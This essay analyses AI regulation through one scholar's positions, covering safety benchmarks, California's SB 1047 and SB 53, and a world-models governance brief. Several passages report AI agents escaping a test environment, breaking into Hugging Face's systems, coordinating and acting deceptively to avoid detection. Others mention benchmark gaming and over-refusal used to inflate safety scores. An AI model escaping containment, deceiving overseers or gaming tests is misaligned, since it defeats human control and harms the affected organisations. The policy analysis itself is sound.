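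The survey is an even weaker guide to policy. Americans who distrust their government on AI might want stricter rules, or they might think officials would write bad ones. Expectations about AI itself also matter. Among the public, 23% think it will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 73% of experts. Better regulation might not reassure someone who mainly fears losing a job.

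### Common tests for safety

There is better evidence for another of Wald's proposals, common benchmarks that would let people compare language models on safety. He makes a similar case for world models. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish capability test results, but that their reporting on safety, fairness and similar concerns is "spotty". If two competitors publish results from different safety tests, a buyer or legislator can't tell which model is safer.

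Companies are also disclosing less in general. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and developers released 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, though some of that increase may reflect wider use of AI and more press attention.

Common benchmarks would make comparisons possible, but they would have the same weaknesses as existing tests. Companies could train their models to pass them, and a fixed set of questions would soon leak or become too easy. To address these problems, Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models take supervised exams in secure environments, with new questions added continually and results released after a delay. These exams would cost more than a public leaderboard, and someone other than the companies would have to run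 them.

A single safety score could also mislead. Recent research cited in the Index found that making a model safer can make it less accurate, so a model could earn a high score by refusing reasonable requests. Separate results for different dangers, published alongside measures of usefulness, would be harder to summarise but more useful to a regulator. The Index's data are a good reason to create such tests, but they don't settle whether the tests should be voluntary or required by law.

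## How does Wald think advanced AI should be regulated?

Wald thinks an AI system should face more rigorous evaluation the closer it gets to physical action or to decisions that affect safety. He said this about world models in August 2026. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and seven colleagues, July 2026) explains the idea more fully. Neither source covers when a government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model.

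### From deepfakes to physical danger

In 2023, Wald was most worried about deepfakes, which he discussed with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in a podcast, Radio and Podcast's *Finding The Wisest Ways To Global AI Regulation* (2023). The broadcasting industry site NAB Amplify reported his fear that once fakes were everywhere, people would lose confidence in anything they saw digitally and believe whatever they liked. He doubted that anyone could stop people from making fakes, so he wanted generative AI platforms, and perhaps social media platforms, to verify media.

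Verification might help less than Wald hoped. A 2025 brief by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, listed on Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page, found that labelling AI-written policy messages as such may not make them less persuasive. But that research was about text and persuasion, so a label could still help someone who wants to know whether a video is real.

By August 2026, Wald was emphasising physical harm. In Stanford HAI's interview about the world models brief, he said that language models mainly create information risks, such as misinformation, bias and copyright violations, whereas errors in a world model can injure or kill people and destroy property. He also worried that governments would come to depend on private simulations that they could not inspect or replace.

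Wald distinguished too sharply between the two kinds of model. Two years earlier, California legislators had voted on a bill meant to stop people from using large AI models for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A language model that helps someone attack a power grid can cause physical harm even if it has no model of a street or a factory.

### Alignment and loss of control

Wald has said little on record about alignment, loss of control or catastrophic risk. The closest he comes is a September 2026 panel he moderated, which Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes. He opened the panel by describing an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents appeared to coordinate with one another and to take deceptive measures because humans might detect them.

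The panelists were more forthcoming. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, said that hundreds of agents had worked together for a long time, and that researchers understand little about the incentives behind such collective behaviour. Surya Ganguli, a physicist, said groups of interacting models can develop properties that single models lack. Rob Reich was more troubled by what looked like deliberate deception than by the coordination, and said there was "genuine cause for concern."

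Wald evidently thought the incident deserved discussion, but his opening question as moderator doesn't establish his own position. According to George Mason University's list of his appearances, the Reno Gazette Journal quoted him in a January 2024 article headed "We need to outsmart artificial intelligence before it can outsmart us", but we can't tell from the headline whether he agreed with it. Nor can we conclude from his silence that he dismisses the danger.

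### What he has said about laws

In the 2023 podcast, Wald looked to lawmakers in the European Union and the United Kingdom for guidance on American rules, according to NAB Amplify. The EU was negotiating a single law to cover AI across the economy, while the British government planned to leave AI to its existing regulators, so looking to both did not settle which approach the United States should take.

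That November he co-wrote two analyses of President Biden's executive order on AI. The first, with seven colleagues, was about the order's "achievements", and Stanford HAI's summary presents the order as a sign that America was ready to lead on AI again. The second, published two weeks later with eight colleagues, was based on a tracker of the order's 150 requirements. The tracker was useful because an executive order achieves little until agencies carry it out, and outsiders can't easily follow so many tasks. But counting requirements doesn't show which ones Wald thought were wise. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

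Two months later, Wald and six colleagues replied to the new administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Stanford HAI says they urged the administration to promote open and scientific innovation, base AI policy on evidence and empower government leaders. Hardly anyone opposes using evidence, but people disagree about how much of it a government needs before acting against a danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

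*Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) describes California's SB 1047 as the first American bill that would have required companies building large models to test them for safety. According to GZERO Media (2024), it would have applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train and passed a computing threshold. Their developers would have had to guard against "critical harms", such as mass-casualty events and cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

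Wald gave Bloomberg Technology an interview about SB 1047 on 29 August 2024, as the bill neared final passage. George Mason lists the interview as "CA AI Safety Bill Advances Despite Critics Concerns". Neither that title nor Fei-Fei Li's public opposition to the bill shows whether Wald supported it.

### Li's part in California's rules

In an essay in Fortune that month, Li argued that SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that its shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing open models. She wrote that this would hurt universities, which rely on those models. The $100 million threshold partly addresses this concern, since universities don't train models at that cost, but it doesn't help academics who need companies to keep releasing theirs.

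Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it took no account of whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. Bailey (2024) predicted in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* that the veto could lead to more pragmatic safety policies.

Newsom then asked Li to help lead a group on frontier AI policy, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also advised policymakers to consider potential harms as well as those that had already happened, which answers the question about evidence more clearly than the phrase "evidence-based policy" does alone.

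California's next law, SB 53, adopted much of this. It has been in force since January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). Bailey's prediction therefore looks fairly accurate, if "pragmatic" means a law that a governor would sign. Reich has since joined Newsom's AI advisory group and will help guide the state's new AI safety framework (Pinney, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*, 2026).

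### Renderers, simulators and planners

The July 2026 brief is Wald's most detailed recent statement on regulation. Stanford HAI promotes it as the first comprehensive examination of how to govern world models. The Institute for Security and Technology also published a policy paper on the subject that month, Tran (2026), *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*.

Zhang and colleagues divide world models by what they do. A renderer produces images or video, such as a realistic view of an unbuilt hospital wing. A simulator models how things behave, for example whether a bridge could carry a military convoy. A planner chooses actions, such as a robot's route through a damaged building. Li had published these categories in June on the blog of World Labs, her world model company.

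Renderers are the most commercially mature category, and planners are the least. Most robot demonstrations still involve short, narrow tasks in controlled laboratories. The categories are also merging, as researchers build single networks that render, simulate and control.

A renderer can be dangerous if people mistake it for a simulator, because it learns to make a building look plausible even if the building would not stand up. The brief therefore asks officials to rely on tests of a system's physics rather than on impressive demonstrations. VBench, an early benchmark, scores visual quality and smoothness but not whether a scene obeys physical laws. Newer benchmarks test physical understanding, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that none is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

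### A car that learns the wrong road

Most AI rules deal with what a system produces or what it may do. Zhang and colleagues argue that world models add another thing to regulate, the accuracy of the simulated environment. In their example, a car learns to drive in a simulation that underestimates how easily tyres skid in rain. It learns to go too fast but still passes its safety test, because the test uses the same simulation.

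The brief gives no numbers, but simple physics shows how serious the error could be. Ignoring reaction time, a car's braking distance is *v*² / (2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Suppose the car can detect obstacles up to 50 metres ahead, the real wet road has a coefficient of friction of 0.4, and the simulation assumes 0.7.

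In the simulation, the car travelling at 94 km/h can stop within 50 metres. On the real road it would need 87.5 metres, so it would hit an obstacle 50 metres away at about 62 km/h. The highest safe speed on the real road was 71 km/h.

Running the test a million more times wouldn't help, because every run would assume the same friction. An outside tester who used the developer's simulation would pass the car too. Someone has to compare the simulation with the real world, and in this case a few hard stops on a wet track would be enough.

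An ordinary simulator can also contain a wrong friction value, but an engineer can usually find and correct it. A learned world model may have no such value to correct, because its representation of a wet road comes from training data. This strengthens the case for field tests. But companies use simulation because field tests can't cover every rare event, so Zhang and colleagues also want monitoring and incident reports after a system enters use.

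### What the brief would require

Zhang and colleagues would make the requirements depend on the consequences of an error. An artist using a renderer for concept art would only need the images to look convincing. An engineer planning a bridge would need evidence that the simulator's geometry and physics were correct. A robot maker would have to test the robot's planner repeatedly in varied real conditions.

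They want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to develop shared tests for world models. Agencies for individual sectors would define the conditions to test, such as rain for cars. Until those tests are ready, existing safety regulators would keep requiring rigorous field tests. People other than the developer should run the evaluations and choose the test conditions, because a company that tested only on dry roads would never discover the skidding problem.

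Systems that act in the physical world would keep a time-stamped record of what they detected, inferred and did. After a crash on a wet road, investigators could then check whether the car failed to detect the rain or detected it but miscalculated the tires' grip. The sensor maker might be responsible in the first case and the developer of the simulation in the second.

Government purchasing could create some of these duties without a new general law. An agency that buys self-driving shuttles often has to rely on the vendor's simulator, because only the vendor knows the details of its sensors and past failures. Zhang and colleagues say the agency must be able to examine that simulator and combine it with real-world tests. This is one of their most practical proposals, because a government can refuse to buy a shuttle even where it has no power to ban one, but it wouldn't cover systems that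 governments don't buy.

The remaining proposals concern data. Besides public funding for robot data, the brief recommends that developers delete unnecessary sensor data once they have validated a simulator, so that a model of a city doesn't become a permanent record of where its residents go.

Wald and his co-authors say that a rigid set of rules would be premature, and they offer "strategic guidance" instead. This is understandable, since the tests don't yet exist. But although the brief says policy must define how much real-world validation a system needs, it doesn't suggest an amount for any system. It also proposes no penalties. A congressional aide could use the brief to plan a hearing or a research programme, but would have to work out most of a bill without its help.

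### Should safeguards follow deployment?

The brief's most debatable claim is that safeguards "must attach to the deployment context rather than to the model class." Zhang and colleagues argue that developers could easily game or outgrow thresholds set for each category. If strict rules applied only to planners, for instance, a company could call its planner an interactive simulator.

They are right about those categories, and there are other good reasons to look at how people use a system. The same model might design a film set or train a delivery robot, but only the robot could hit a pedestrian. Regulators of cars and medical devices already know a lot about the conditions in which those products fail.

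But that doesn't make deployment the only sensible place for safeguards. A law can also set thresholds for training cost, computing power or measured abilities, none of which depends on whether a model is a renderer or a planner. Those thresholds become outdated too, because training gets cheaper. Companies can also get around rules about deployment, for example by describing a system that in effect makes decisions as one that only advises people.

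The Hugging Face break-in is a harder problem for the claim because the agents did their damage from a test environment, before any customer could have run a safety check. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system afterwards, so the people best placed to contain the agents worked for the developer. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the EU's AI Act excludes such testing from the law, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026).

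SB 53 comes closer to covering this stage because it places duties on developers. Among other things, the largest developers must give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the law was already in force when the agents got out in 2026. It mostly requires companies to disclose their precautions and report failures, so a developer can comply and still have weak containment.

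Developers also matter after deployment. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a response that adds the brief's idea to an existing set of AI principles, would require whoever deploys a system to show that its learned environment is valid for the intended use. It would also require more detailed records than the brief would, including the versions of the model and simulator and any human interventions. But a hospital or bus company can't validate a simulator that the vendor won't let it inspect, so a duty on the deployer will often work only if the developer has a duty to provide access.

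Relying on deployers alone would also be wasteful. If a hundred companies train vehicles in the same faulty simulation, each would have to discover the wet-road error separately, although the developer could correct it once for everybody.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They write that their approach builds on existing governance of language models and frontier AI, and that many of its priorities "apply with equal force to world models." On this reading, deployment rules would add to developers' duties rather than replace them, so Li could sign the brief without contradicting the earlier report she co-led, which recommended that frontier developers do more.

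The qualification is easy to miss in the brief. The sentence about deployment context appears on page 5 and again in large type beside the text, while the statement that the approach builds on frontier governance is on page 12. A legislator reading quickly could reasonably conclude that rules for developers are a mistake.

Lawmakers could fix much of the problem with a small change, by counting a company's internal tests as a deployment context whenever the system can reach the internet or control a machine. Before testing, the developer would then have to show that its containment worked, just as a carmaker would have to show that its simulated rain was slippery enough.
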